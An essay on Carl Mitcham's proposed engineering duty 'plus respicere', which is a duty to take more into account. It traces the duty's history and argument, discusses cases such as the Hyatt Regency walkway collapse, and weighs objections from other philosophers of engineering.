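# Carl Mitcham's duty "plus respicere": the engineer's obligation to take more into account

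## What Mitcham proposed, and the argument for it

The duty plus respicere is an obligation that the American philosopher Carl Mitcham ascribed to engineers in 1994. The Latin means roughly "to take more into account". Mitcham proposed that as engineers' technical powers grow, they ought to consider a wider range of things before they act. Mitcham, born in 1941, was a founding member of the Society for Philosophy and Technology, edited the *Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Ethics* and is professor emeritus at the Colorado School of Mines. His proposal was part of a dispute among engineers, dating from about 1900, over what they are responsible for and to whom.

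### Engineering codes before and after the Second World War

In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, the publishing site of the Spanish bank BBVA, Mitcham observes that engineering has no ideal as plain as health in medicine or justice in law, and that engineers' codes of conduct reflect this lack. The first engineers were soldiers who built and operated battering rams and catapults, and they owed obedience as other soldiers did. Civil engineers, who designed roads, water supplies and sewers from the 18th century on, kept the habit of obedience and stayed loyal to whatever institution they served.

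The habit broke down in the United States in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, as engineers gained numbers and power and came into conflict with their superiors. The historian Edwin Layton called this the "revolt of the engineers", and according to Mitcham it brought the word "responsibility" into engineering ethics. Henry Goslee Prout, a former military engineer who managed a railway signal company, told an audience at Cornell in 1906 that engineers, more than all others, would guide humanity forward. The technocracy movement wanted engineers to hold political power, with efficiency as the profession's ideal. Mitcham objects that this ideal tends to undermine democracy, and that both communist and fascist regimes appealed to it. He also objects that efficiency, as a ratio of outputs to inputs, has no definite meaning until someone decides what to count as either.

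From the late 1940s, American engineering societies increasingly put the public first in their codes. Writers on engineering ethics call this rule the paramountcy clause. Smith (2012), in *The Responsibilities of Engineers*, quotes its usual wording: engineers are to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". In practice the older loyalties have persisted. *Science, Business, and Public good* (2025), a study of the codes and websites of engineers' associations, points to histories in which scientific authority and the economic bottom line have driven engineers' work since the turn of the 20th century.

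Mitcham says engineers adopted the public's welfare as their standard after failing to find a technical one, and often knew rather little about that welfare. He does not present this history as steady moral progress. In *Responsibility* (2005), his overview entry for the encyclopedia, he even grants that engineering's responsibilities may seem to have contracted compared with those of science. The paramountcy clause ranks the public above the client but does not specify how far an engineer must look to find out what will hurt the public. The duty plus respicere is best read as an answer to that question.

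### The texts and the Latin phrase

Mitcham laid the groundwork in a 1987 essay, "Responsibility and Technology: The Expanding Relationship", and named the duty in 1994 in a chapter for Kristin Shrader-Frechette's *Ethics of Scientific Research*. Shrader-Frechette and Laura Westra reprinted the chapter, Mitcham's *Engineering Design Research and Social Responsibility* (1997), in their collection *Technology and Values*. Engineering design research is the modelling, testing and prototyping that engineers do to work out a design before anyone builds or sells it. The topic was a slightly odd fit for a book about science. Kline notes in *Balancing Priorities* that scientists have long held that social responsibility is not their main concern because they produce basic knowledge rather than technology, an argument that people who test prototypes can hardly make.

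Mitcham restated the argument in the 2005 entry and again in the BBVA OpenMind essay, which is undated but cites work from 2009. This account relies on those two restatements, not on the 1994 chapter. Both restatements discuss the duty itself only briefly, and each uses the Latin phrase once, in the last sentence of a paragraph about inventors.

The wording of the duty varies slightly. In the later essay it is "to enlarge an agent's circumspection"; in the encyclopedia it is to include more in one's circumspection. A Portuguese adaptation of the entry, Mitcham's *Os desafios colocados pela tecnologia à responsabilidade ética* (2006), describes it as widening the field of vision, which is perhaps the clearest of the three. "Circumspection" here means the range of things an agent looks at before acting, and has little to do with caution, its everyday sense. The Latin verb fits this reading,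 since *respicere* means to look back at or have regard for. It is the source of the English "respect", whereas "responsibility" comes from *respondere*, to answer or to promise in return. Taken literally, the duty covers what engineers attend to but not how much weight they should give to what they find, so an engineer could satisfy the wording by looking at a great deal and then building the project anyway.

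Mitcham's *The Importance of Philosophy to Engineering* (1998) describes a similar duty, an "imperative to remain connected", and refers readers in a note to the 1994 chapter for a "different but related" account of it.

### The argument from growing power

Mitcham's argument starts from a contrast between craft and engineering. Its steps are set out in order below, though Mitcham does not number them and they come from passages some way apart in his BBVA OpenMind essay.

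1. Craft dealt with what hand and eye could reach. Masons learned how stone stacks and potters how clay holds its shape, and both knew from the injuries and deaths of others which substances to keep out of their lungs. They handled fire with care and needed no theory of responsibility to do so.
2. Engineers work on things that nobody experiences directly. They calculate centres of gravity, pressures, flows and resistances, use instruments to reach the composition of matter at the level of atoms and molecules, and try out designs systematically or in miniature.
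3. Because engineers can put these hidden forces to use, the effects of what they make spread much further than those of a pot or a wall. Mitcham's examples include nuclear weapons, chemical pollution, the loss of species and changes to the climate.
4. The makers must therefore respond to more factors than craft tradition ever covered. Mitcham names the material world, the economy and consumer demand, and leaves the list open. As power increases, the list lengthens.

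Mitcham argues least for the claim that effects spread further. He mostly illustrates it, and it does not follow from the contrast with craft alone. People with axes cleared whole forests, and an engineer may calculate every part of a footbridge that affects only people nearby. Hidden forces and far-reaching effects often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The argument is stronger if the duty grows with the reach of the effects, whatever produces them. The contrast with craft then explains why ordinary perception, which lets a potter see a crack, no longer gives enough warning of dangers such as radiation or the load on a hidden joint.

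Mitcham's best illustration comes from medicine. People once recognised death by the stopping of heart or breath. When doctors became able to keep both going artificially, that sign was no longer reliable, and a definition of death had to include instrument readings of the brain. Technical power had created something new that doctors had to take into account. The example also shows that Mitcham has more than engineers in mind. By the end of the essay he suggests that all citizens of a technological society have become engineers of a sort.

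Mitcham's example of an inventor is Thomas Edison, who built an electric device to count votes in a legislature and then discovered that the legislators preferred their old method. Edison resolved never again to invent something because he thought people needed it without first asking them what they wanted. Mitcham takes this as the moment when an inventor learns to respond to the world beyond the workbench, and in both restatements the duty plus respicere follows within a few lines.

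### From "needs to" to "ought to"

Mitcham writes that as inventors' powers increase, so will their "need" to respond to more factors, and he then quickly turns this need into a duty. But needing to do something is different from having a duty to do it. Edison needed to consult legislators if he wanted to sell them machines. If he had been rich enough not to care about sales, or had kept building vote counters for his own amusement, he would have wasted his time but wronged nobody. Mitcham partly concedes this when he remarks in passing that marketing did not yet exist.

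Legislators may have good reasons to count slowly, since a slow count leaves time to bargain or to change one's mind, and an inventor who asked would learn something about how an assembly works as well as what it will buy. Even so, Edison's rule directs attention to customers. It gives a factory owner no reason to think about the people downstream, who buy nothing from the factory and drink its waste. In some cases following it would do harm, because what customers want may be exactly what harms everyone else. Another of Mitcham's examples has the same weakness. He rightly observes that scarcity and physical work once kept people's diets healthy, whereas eating well in a world of industrial food takes nutritional science and attention to labels. But a person who ignores the labels is, in most cases, only imprudent.

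So the argument needs a further premise about why engineers owe other people this wider attention. Before and after the Edison passage, Mitcham discusses three thinkers who might supply it. Their views appear below as he reports them.

Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher who wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility*, comes closest to stating the premise. He argued that responsibility had little place in earlier moral theories because it is "a function of power and knowledge", and people used to have little of either. They did what was right in the case before them and left distant consequences to fate. With modern technology, people can affect the condition of the whole planet and the survival of future generations, and Jonas held that power joined to reason carries responsibility with it. If he is right, growing power directly implies growing duty. The Second Vatican Council had said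 much the same in 1965, in *Gaudium et spes*, which states that an increase in human powers broadens the responsibility of individuals and communities.

Two difficulties remain with Jonas. First, Mitcham quotes the principle that power brings responsibility but does not defend it, so a reader who doubts it is given little reason to accept it. Second, Jonas supports the claim that somebody must take more into account, but he does not show how much of that duty falls to the engineer. He describes care for the future of mankind as the overruling duty of "collective human action". An engineer designing one valve in one plant is part of that collective, but so are the plant's owners, its regulators and the people who buy what it makes.

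The American philosopher Richard McKeon found that the noun "responsibility" came into moral and political writing only in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, as democracy spread. In his account, an older order based on hierarchy and inherited duty weakened when the scientific view of the world no longer supported it. Equality and self-interest were not enough to replace it, and on their own they produced the worst exploitation of the Industrial Revolution. Responsibility supplied what was missing, because people would still pursue their own interests but would recognise the interests and actions of others as they did so. Mitcham sees the same pattern in technology, where dutiful artisans who followed tradition were no longer enough, and inventors who made whatever they pleased were not an adequate replacement.

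This fixes part of the problem with the Edison story, because customers are no longer the only people whose interests count. But McKeon's account is a history of how an idea arose and what trouble it met. A society that needs responsible inventors has a reason to encourage them. That need gives an individual inventor a reason to be responsible only if people owe a share in what their society needs, and the history does not establish that they do. It also does not explain why the duty should grow, since an interest in other people's welfare is as fitting for a village blacksmith as for the designer of a power station.

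John Ladd, also an American philosopher, argued that as medical technology expanded, doctors in private practice came to depend on technical services and lost much of their professional independence. An ethics of roles, which derives a person's obligations from the position they hold, could then no longer settle the moral problems between doctors and society. Ladd argued that this required an ethics of power, with responsibility as the ethical side of power. This is the most useful of the three ideas for Mitcham's purposes. It would explain why engineers cannot excuse overlooking something by saying it was outside their job description, since obligations that come from the power to affect people extend as far as that power.

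Yet Ladd's own example counts against a simple reading of the claim that engineers' duty grows with their power. His doctors work with stronger technology but have less control over it. An engineer in a large firm may be in a similar position, since the profession can do vastly more than it could a century ago while any single member decides less. The phrase "as their technological powers increase" is true of engineers as a group, but one has to find out case by case whether it is true of a particular engineer on a particular project, and the duty would grow or shrink accordingly.

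Mitcham also describes a parallel change in the law. Under Roman law, people could sue for damage only if someone had caused it on purpose or through negligence. Industrial societies added strict liability, which makes people liable for harm even when they are not at fault. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868, water from a mill owner's reservoir had escaped through an abandoned shaft and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not known of the shaft, and perhaps could not have known, but he still had to pay because storing water above its natural level was a hazard in itself. Rylands owned the mill and Fletcher the mine, though Mitcham's retellings swap their names. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the Supreme Court of California applied strict liability to manufacturers whose defective products injure people. Roger Traynor wrote for the court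 that the manufacturers should bear the costs, rather than injured people who are "powerless to protect themselves".

Traynor's phrase contains a better candidate for the missing premise than the Edison story does. Mitcham says that liability expanded because users find it increasingly hard to judge what technological products will do. If people cannot see a hazard or guard against it, they depend on the product's maker to have looked for it, and a maker who knows this owes them that effort. Mitcham does not put the premise in those words, but it would connect growing power to a duty towards others and cover the people downstream as well as the customers.

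The legal history cannot prove that such a duty exists. Courts may have good reasons unrelated to blame for deciding who pays. Mitcham also notes that criminal liability contracted over the centuries, as courts came to punish unintended harm less severely than intended harm, so the law did not move in only one direction. Strict liability is an imperfect model for a duty to look further, because a manufacturer who studied every way a product might fail pays the same compensation as one who studied none. Negligence, the older ground for a suit, is a closer model, because a court has to ask what the maker should have considered beforehand.

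## What the duty asks of a practising engineer

The duty plus respicere concerns what engineers look at and think about before they decide. It differs from a duty to prevent all harm, because an engineer can fail to prevent harm without being at fault. Suppose an engineer designing a factory's waste pond thinks about the nearby wells, has the ground surveyed and lines the pond to suit. If the pond leaks years later through a crack that no survey could have found, the engineer has still kept the duty. An engineer who never thinks about the wells breaks it, even if the pond happens to be built on clay and nobody is hurt. Mitcham allows that the engineer Henry Petroski may be right that failure is inherent in engineering, but adds that "not all failures are equal". One way to tell failures apart is to ask what the people involved would have noticed if they had looked.

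The paramountcy clause settles a conflict between the public and a client only after somebody has noticed it, and the engineer with the lucky pond never noticed one.

Taking something into account usually means more than looking at it, which is all the literal wording of the duty requires. On a more sensible reading, engineers have taken the wells into account only if the wells could have changed the design. One can ask them what survey result would have made them move the pond. If no result would have, they did not deliberate about the wells. Two engineers who pass this test could still disagree about how much risk to a well would justify the cost of moving a pond.

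### What makes a design better

In his 1998 article, Mitcham criticises how American engineers learn what design is. At the time, the Accreditation Board for Engineering and Technology, which certifies engineering degrees in the United States, defined design as devising a system, component or process "to meet desired needs". An older definition of engineering had ended with the words "for the benefit of humankind", and Mitcham objects that the Board had quietly dropped the reference to benefit. He argues that, on the Board's definition alone, an engineer would be a hired gun who could serve the profession equally well by designing concentration camps or non-polluting chemical plants.

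Mitcham's own evidence shows that the complaint is only partly fair. The Board also required at least half a year of humanities and social sciences, so that engineers would know their social responsibilities and be "better able to consider related factors in the decision-making process". That requirement is close to the duty plus respicere. The older definition was not much of a safeguard either. Thomas Tredgold, who drafted it in 1828, wrote of the "use and convenience of man", and many convenient things do harm. The complaint still applies to where students learn about the wider factors. If they meet these factors in a history course and then learn in the design course to satisfy a stated objective, they may reasonably conclude that considering such factors is not part of designing.

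Louis Bucciarelli, an engineer who studied other engineers as an ethnographer, found that people generally expected engineering students not to get bogged down in "philosophical" diversions. Yet he ended his study by asking a philosophical question himself, which was what engineers mean by a better design. He argued that because design is a social process, there are always alternatives, and some must be better than others.

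The philosopher Brey (2022) distinguishes four ways a design can be good: it can perform its function well, meet its list of requirements, be good for someone or something, or support moral values such as privacy. A product can meet every requirement and still damage people's health if nobody put health on the list. The Board's phrase "desired needs" covers function and requirements. The duty plus respicere requires the engineer to consider what the list left out. Brey goes further and ranks the good of society above function and requirements, which gives some guidance on weighing, but Mitcham's duty does not depend on this ranking.

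### The imperative to remain connected

Mitcham finds an ethical impulse in design work and calls it, "for want of a better phrase", the imperative to remain connected. He explains it mostly by example. Goethe's Faust becomes a civil engineer late in life, builds dams and drains marshes, and inadvertently kills innocent people. Mitcham suggests that Faust has lost his connection to the limits of the human condition. The Russian engineer Peter Palchinsky stayed connected to people's practical knowledge of the world, refused to separate technical knowledge from humane ideals, and was executed under Stalin. The American engineer Clive Dym worked on computer models of design partly to help designers and construction crews understand each other.

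These are rather different things to stay connected to, and Mitcham does not rank them. Remaining connected seems to differ in emphasis from the duty plus respicere. The duty is to take more into account, while remaining connected means keeping in mind things that engineers might forget as a project passes from person to person. An engineer may know that somebody has to build the design but forget it while drawing.

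### The Hyatt Regency walkways

Mitcham's main case is the collapse of two walkways into the crowded atrium of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, on 17 July 1981. The National Bureau of Standards' official inquiry, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), reported 113 dead and 186 injured. Later Missouri records give 114 dead, according to BTW Media.

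The fourth-floor walkway hung from the roof on six steel rods, and the second-floor walkway hung directly below it. Each walkway rested on hollow steel beams. The rods passed through the beams, and a nut and washer under each beam held it up. In the approved drawings, each rod ran unbroken from the roof, through the fourth-floor beam, to the second-floor beam. The steel fabricator's drawings replaced each rod with two, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and another from that beam to the second-floor beam.

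P is the load that one walkway puts on one connection. With a continuous rod, the nut under the fourth-floor beam carries P, because the lower walkway's load goes straight into the rod. With two rods, the lower walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam, so the nut under that beam carries 2P. Similarly, if two people are hanging on a rope and the lower one holds the upper one's ankles instead of the rope, the rope bears the same weight, but the upper person's grip has to support them both.

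A typical fourth-floor span weighed 16,500 pounds on the drawings, and the designers had to allow another 24,100 pounds for people. Each connection carried half the total, so the load on it, P, was about 20.3 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds). Multiplying P by a safety factor of 1.67 gives the strength a connection should have had under the city's building code. The Bureau estimated the actual strength by loading replicas, and some salvaged pieces, until they failed.

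| Kips per connection | One continuous rod, as approved | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load on the fourth-floor connection | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Strength expected under the code | 33.9 | 68 |
| Average strength estimated from tests | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Heaviest load on any connection at the collapse | 11.5 | 21.4 |

The 11.5 figure is the Bureau's estimate for a second-floor connection, which would have been much the same with continuous rods. As built, the fourth-floor connections had a little over a quarter of the strength they needed. The walkways' own weight took up nearly all of that strength, putting up to 18.9 kips on a single connection before anyone stepped onto them. The Bureau estimated that no more than 63 people were on the two walkways, and they added about 2.5 kips at the most heavily loaded point. With continuous rods, the walkways would have stayed up that evening.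 They would still have had only about 60 percent of the legally required strength, and a full design load would have left almost no margin.

Mitcham blames poor communication. In his account, rods of the necessary length were not available, so the contractor substituted two without understanding how the load would move. He also faults the designers for not recognising that their detail was hard to build, which set up the error. He concludes that better connection between design and construction is a moral as well as a technical imperative. The Bureau's figures show that this explanation is incomplete, since a contractor who understood the original drawing and followed it would still have built a substandard joint.

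The structural designers had not properly considered how a nut concentrates load on a thin steel flange, and had specified no plate or stiffener to spread it. The city's codes office approved plans that fell short of its own code. The fabricator changed the rods without tracing how the new arrangement would carry the load, and the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the result as reviewed. In April 1978 the project team agreed to add gypsum board to the walkways for fire safety. The board came to about 13 percent of a typical span's weight, and the Bureau could not tell whether anyone had adjusted the structure to carry it.

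Ordinary competence already covered most of what went wrong at the Hyatt Regency. Engineers should check joints, add up the weights and read drawings before stamping them, with or without the duty plus respicere. The duty adds something at two points. First, designers would also picture a fabricator trying to make the part, which a strength calculation does not require. A designer who did so might have foreseen the substitution. Second, after part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction in October 1979, the duty would have given the inspectors a reason to examine the design of the walkways. Their contract dealt mainly with the cause of the roof collapse, and they could fulfil it without looking further. The case therefore illustrates the duty well but is weak evidence that engineers needed a new one.

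### Midstream modulation

In *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (2006), Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham proposed a way for engineers to widen their attention as they work. They cite the 1994 chapter in which Mitcham named the duty, but for its separate observation that engineers routinely exclude broader considerations to keep their thinking manageable. This is often sensible, since nobody can size a beam while also thinking about the building's economic effects. The practical problem is deciding when to consider what was excluded.

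Fisher and colleagues divide the life of a technology into three stages. Upstream, governments and funders decide what research to authorise. Midstream, scientists and engineers carry it out. Downstream, people adopt, adapt or reject the results. The control dilemma affects the first and last stages, because funders act before anyone knows what a technology will do, and regulators often act too late to change much. Midstream, researchers know more than the funders did and can still alter the design. Midstream modulation means adjusting research and design at this stage by making the social side of the work visible to the people doing it.

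The starting point is the adjustments researchers already make without thinking of them as adjustments, which Fisher and colleagues call de facto modulation. Suppose a laboratory developing a coating uses a certain solvent because the last student did. The researchers write the choice down as a decision, with the alternatives and what influenced it. They may then see that the solvent also determines what a factory's workers will breathe and what the factory will have to dispose of. The modulation is then reflexive, meaning that the researchers understand their own part in a larger system. If they go on to make low toxicity a criterion for choosing solvents, it becomes goal-directed.

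Only goal-directed modulation requires changing the coating. Fisher and colleagues treat awareness as the immediate aim, and they expect fewer chances to change a technology's course than to notice something about it. They also quote a warning that modulation is "an empty phrase" unless someone specifies the goals or criteria. Midstream modulation therefore fits the duty plus respicere well and has the same gap. It gives engineers a routine for noticing the effect on the workers' lungs but no way to decide how much extra cost is justified to protect them.

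Fisher and Mahajan tried the method with nanotechnology researchers in a university engineering laboratory. They aimed only to make the researchers aware that they could make different research decisions, though one researcher did change several. Fisher and Mahajan found that social influences were already affecting engineering decisions, and that the researchers came to see they could adjust those decisions in response. The conversations did not hamper the research and in some respects improved it.

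This result is encouraging but small, and it comes from two of the people who proposed the method. It shows that wider attention can change technical work without anyone ordering a change, but not how often that happens or whether the altered decisions were better for anyone outside the laboratory. A later programme, STIR, places humanists and social scientists in laboratories to examine decisions with the researchers. *Socio-technical Integration Research*, a chapter on the programme, describes midstream modulation as a framework for relating changes in research to changes in researchers' awareness of its context. That relationship is the right thing to study, because the duty has little practical value if awareness does not change what people build.

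### Moral sensitivity as a test

Mitcham's later work with Kathryn Weaver, mostly about nurses, offers a partial test of whether an engineer has noticed enough. According to *How Engineers Can Care from a Distance* (van Grunsven, Marin and colleagues, 2023), Weaver and Mitcham divide moral sensitivity into moral perception, affectivity and dividing loyalties. Moral perception is a sudden gut reaction that interrupts routine and alerts a professional that something needs attention. Affectivity means putting oneself in the client's place. Dividing loyalties means stepping back from one's closest relationships to consult other people and sources, including expert opinion and professional codes. Weaver and Mitcham think a professional needs all three and should move back and forth between them, since a gut reaction can mislead and a code may reflect the interests of the powerful.

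Van Grunsven and colleagues doubt that this transfers easily to engineering. A nurse can see a patient wince, but engineers rarely meet the people their work affects, and nobody can design a bridge around the particular needs of everyone who will cross it. So they propose two kinds of care that work at a distance. Engineers can treat a few people as representatives of a larger group and attend to those people's needs, or they can respond to a vulnerability that everyone shares, our dependence on technology.

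The objection is strong, and the Hyatt Regency case supports it. Engineers reviewing a shop drawing don't see the people who will stand on the walkway, so nothing jolts them, and a reviewer who waits for a jolt will approve the drawing. Dividing loyalties is a more useful test because it leaves evidence. A supervisor can ask whom the engineer consulted apart from the client, and what the engineer did when they disagreed. The answers can reveal that an engineer considered only the client's wishes, but they can't prove that an engineer considered enough, since even a long list of people consulted may omit the fabricator.

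## Objections: is the duty too wide, and is it the engineer's?

Published criticism that names the duty plus respicere is hard to find. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists 11 works that cite the 1997 reprint of Mitcham's chapter, including papers on automated vehicles, urban infrastructure and the responsibilities of engineers. But a writer can cite the chapter without discussing the duty, as Fisher and colleagues do. Smith cites it for the historical point that American engineers of the 1960s and 1970s criticised the technocracy movement for its lack of social consciousness. The main objections come from debates about broad engineering duties in general and apply to Mitcham's duty only by extension.

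### A duty with no stopping point

Mitcham asks engineers to take more into account but does not say how much is enough. An engineer who has considered the wells near a waste pond could go on to consider the birds that land on it, the lorries that serve it and the price of nearby houses. Aslaksen, in a paper for the Royal Society of New South Wales, accepts that engineers bear some responsibility for the direction in which society develops, but asks how anyone could define that responsibility operationally or quantify it.

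The lack of a limit matters most after an accident. Investigators can always name something the engineer did not consider, and if the duty is unlimited, that omission is enough to show a breach. People who will break a duty whatever they do have little reason to try to keep it. Engineers also have limited attention, and an afternoon spent on house prices leaves less time to check the pond's lining.

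A reply can draw on *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* (2004), by the philosopher Caroline Whitbeck. She distinguishes obligations, which specify an act ("do not take bribes"), from responsibilities, which specify an end, such as public safety, and leave the professional to work out the means. Working out the means is like design in that there is rarely one correct answer, but some answers are clearly wrong. An acceptable answer must also leave enough time for other major responsibilities. This limit is rough, but it rules out the afternoon spent on house prices.

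Whitbeck also describes how engineers have widened their attention in practice. They have to ask whether a device is safe in its intended use, as boilers often were not. They also have to consider likely accidents and common misuse, such as children playing house in a clothes dryer. Finally, they have to ask whether a design tempts people to skimp on maintenance, as with the American Airlines DC-10 that crashed in 1979 after maintenance crews took time-saving shortcuts.

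Her last question is whether the device is safe alongside other technologies. In one case, a hospital patient recovering from a heart attack was connected to an electrocardiograph and had a catheter in the heart, and the two were plugged into opposite walls. A janitor in the next room plugged in a vacuum cleaner with a near short, which sent current along the ground wire and killed the patient.

A list like this sets a minimum for the duty. An engineer who ignores common misuse today has considered too little, even if an engineer a century ago might have been excused for it. But engineers built the list largely from past accidents, so it helps least with new technology, where a duty that grows with power ought to matter most. Whitbeck recognizes this problem and asks when an accident might be so bad that we must prevent it rather than learn from it.

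### The limits of foresight

In 1980, David Collingridge described the control dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know its effects, factories, habits and laws have formed around it and make it hard to change. An engineer in 1890 could have studied a motor car for years without foreseeing the growth of suburbs. If the duty requires engineers to look for effects early, they will often find almost no evidence of them.

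Some failures may be impossible to foresee. Whitbeck draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used the term "normal accidents" for failures in complex systems where one event quickly triggers another. In these accidents, several components fail and interact in a way that neither the designer nor the operator could have anticipated. Adding a safety device may not help, because the device is one more component that can fail, or because people respond by taking more risks. When ships gained better safety equipment, captains under competitive pressure sailed faster, and the accident rate did not fall.

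Users are hard to predict too. Graeff (2025), in *Civic Virtue among Engineers*, reports that a common reaction among students is that nobody can anticipate how people will misuse a technology and that we must accept misuse if we want progress. Whitbeck partly agrees, because an engineer who tried to forestall every harmful misuse might also block important good uses. In *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, a longitudinal survey, more students at the end than at the beginning rejected the idea that risky uses of new technologies are completely the users' responsibility. This shows growing concern for the public, but it is not evidence that anyone can foresee the uses.

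In the duty's defence, it requires engineers to pay attention, not to predict correctly. They can take uncertainty itself into account by making a system simpler, or by building it to survive failures whose causes nobody has predicted. The designers of ARPANET, a predecessor of the internet, planned for lost packets and failed nodes without needing to know why any particular node would fail. *Engineering Responsibility for Hazardous Technologies* (1987) adds that engineers should tell the public about the limits of the scientific knowledge behind their judgments. Engineers can do that even when they can foresee very little. They can also keep looking as the work goes on, as in midstream modulation, instead of making one forecast at the start.

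The limits of foresight therefore do not remove the duty to look, but they reduce the good that looking can do. Whitbeck notes that simplifying a system may be beyond its designers' control, and telling the public that a risk is unknown does not reduce the risk.

### The case for narrower duties

The American engineer Frank Collins argued in 1973 that engineers have no general responsibility for what technology does, only special responsibilities. According to Mitcham's essay for BBVA OpenMind, Collins thought engineers could exercise these in their daily work, through their technical societies, and by contributing their expertise to public debates about destructive uses of technology. He did not think engineers could plead ignorance as scientists might, because the purposes of engineering are "usually highly visible". He thought the public naturally blamed engineers for technology's failures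 because they had claimed full credit for its achievements for years. However, a technology's effects are harder to see than its purpose. In the hospital example, everyone knew what the vacuum cleaner was for but did not foresee its effects.

James Stieb's position is narrower still. According to Smith, Stieb would hold engineers only to professional competence and avoiding harm, and would drop the commonly accepted duty to benefit humanity. One advantage of a narrow duty is that everyone knows who holds it. If everybody on a project is supposed to consider everything, each of them may assume that somebody else has considered the wells.

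Whitbeck's *Investigating Professional Responsibility* (2004) gives another reason for keeping duties specific. Professions have different rules because their work creates different dangers. A doctor who withdraws from a case must give the patient enough notice to find another doctor. Whitbeck found no equivalent rule for engineers, whose clients are less vulnerable. In a book that Mitcham quotes, she concludes that most moral responsibilities are special ones, belonging only to some people.

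These views conflict with the duty plus respicere less than they seem to. In Stieb's view, engineers must avoid causing harm, and they can hardly do so without looking for possible harm. Collins's third responsibility already takes engineers well beyond design work. In Mitcham's summary of Whitbeck, special responsibilities come from personal relationships or from special knowledge and powers. If so, engineers who gain new powers also gain new responsibilities, and the duty plus respicere could itself be a role responsibility whose scope grows with those powers.

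Smith has a more developed account of what engineers owe as engineers. He borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that a practice has its own standards of excellence. In his view, structural engineers must learn, follow and improve those standards, which include their technical codes. He holds that engineers who pursue excellence in engineering have fulfilled their obligations to society.

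Smith tests the account on Sleipner A, a concrete offshore platform that failed off Norway in 1991. The engineers followed the Norwegian concrete code, which derived from an American one that let designers use less reinforcement against shear (forces that make one part of a wall slide past another) where a wall was under heavy compression. Laboratory work later indicated that the wall would probably have held if it had been designed to a different American code. The engineers had also modelled the stresses with skewed elements, against standard practice. Smith concludes that engineers must understand where their codes come from and when they stop applying.

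So even a duty confined to technical standards required the Sleipner engineers to look beyond the code they were using. But everything they missed was still structural engineering, which supports Smith. His account is weaker where a structure causes harm by working as designed, as when the reservoir behind a sound dam floods a village.

### Engineers' limited knowledge

Mitcham himself supplied one of the better arguments against broad duties. In an abstract for the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Workshop on Philosophy & Engineering* (2008), he separated strong professions from weak ones. Medicine and law are strong because their ideal goals are well embedded in training and practice. The military and business are weak because they either lack such ideals or teach little of the relevant knowledge. Mitcham argued, admitting that he meant to provoke, that engineering has more in common with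 the weak professions. Engineers promise to put public health and welfare first, but their training is mostly technical and teaches them little about health or welfare, whereas doctors study health for years before they practice.

A wide duty can also conflict with engineers' professional codes. Civil and mechanical engineers' societies in the United States require members to work only in areas of their competence, and Whitbeck considers it unethical in itself for engineers to go beyond it. A bridge designer who tried to fulfil the duty plus respicere by doing amateur epidemiology would break the code. An older worry is that such a duty could encourage engineers to believe again, as the technocrats did, that they understand the public's good.

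But it takes less knowledge to see that a question exists than to answer it. The bridge designer only has to notice that people live beside the approach road and ask someone who can estimate how many of them will develop asthma. Sometimes only an engineer is in a position to notice. A cardiologist would have known what current does to a heart, but probably not that a vacuum cleaner next door could supply that current.

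In *Designing the Future*, a cover story for the National Society of Professional Engineers, Kaplan-Leiserson (2015) suggests that licensed engineers may be especially qualified to examine technology's long-term implications. The claim is plausible for the long-term effects of ground wires but doubtful for those of suburbs.

Engineers still need some knowledge to notice a problem. A designer who has never heard that exhaust damages lungs will look at nearby houses and see nothing wrong. If engineers owe this duty, Mitcham's complaint about the profession implies that engineering schools owe them enough education to recognise when they need help.

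According to an online summary, *Is Engineering Philosophically Weak?*, a book chapter that answers Mitcham's 2008 paper, gives another reply. Doctors often treat disease without promoting health, and lawyers sometimes put correct procedure ahead of justice. What they achieve owes much to the institutions around them, which also lead people to presume that a lawyer who serves a client serves society. Nobody can presume that about an engineer, whose projects serve many different values. The chapter's lesson is that engineers should distrust simple ideals. Its argument also gives them a reason to accept the duty plus respicere, because if they cannot presume that serving a client serves the public, they have to check whether it does.

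### Changing the process instead

Richard Devon, in *Towards a Social Ethics of Technology*, thinks that ethics is incomplete if it studies only how individuals behave. People make most decisions about technology together, so he proposes a "social ethics" that studies the arrangements by which they decide. His cases include the DC-10 airliner, which had a troubled history before the 1979 crash. Engineers at a subcontractor had concerns about the aircraft, which one of them recorded in what became known as the Applegate memo. Devon says there was no legal way for these concerns to reach the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversaw safety. An engineer in such a system could fully meet the duty plus respicere without changing anything.

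Devon adds that an ethics focused on individuals tends to leave engineers choosing between obeying their employer and blowing the whistle, when other arrangements might spare them the choice. *Is Engineering Philosophically Weak?* has a similar argument about soldiers. If each soldier acted on their own idea of what would bring peace, the army would stop functioning, and peace might be no closer.

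Developers and students describe the same constraint. In interviews for *The Ethics of Electronic Tracking Devices in Dementia Care*, developers felt less responsible when they doubted that they could influence their organisation's decisions. The future engineers surveyed in *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics* explained other engineers' ethical lapses mainly by commercial pressure, hierarchy and gaps in regulation. These perceptions are weak evidence of what engineers are actually responsible for, since it is convenient to believe that one has no influence.

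Devon wants decision-making to embody two values, cognizance and inclusion. Cognizance is the obligation to understand a technology's implications as fully as possible. Inclusion means having the right people take part, among them those who will live with the result. He describes Danish panels of lay people who question experts about a technology such as genetic engineering and then report to parliament. The panels ask who will own the technology, who will pay and who will benefit, questions a design team may never raise.

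Devon offers all this as a complement to individual ethics, and cognizance is very close to the duty plus respicere, except that everyone involved owes it. Each approach also depends on the other. Devon blames the Hyatt Regency collapse on poor arrangements, in which nobody consulted the construction engineers at the outset or checked the change to the rods. Yet three parties had approved the change on paper, so an arrangement for checking existed, and the people in it did not look hard enough. Devon's case for better processes depends partly on work not yet done. He reports encouraging results from Denmark, but says the field still needs a method and a great deal of research.

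### From engineers to citizens

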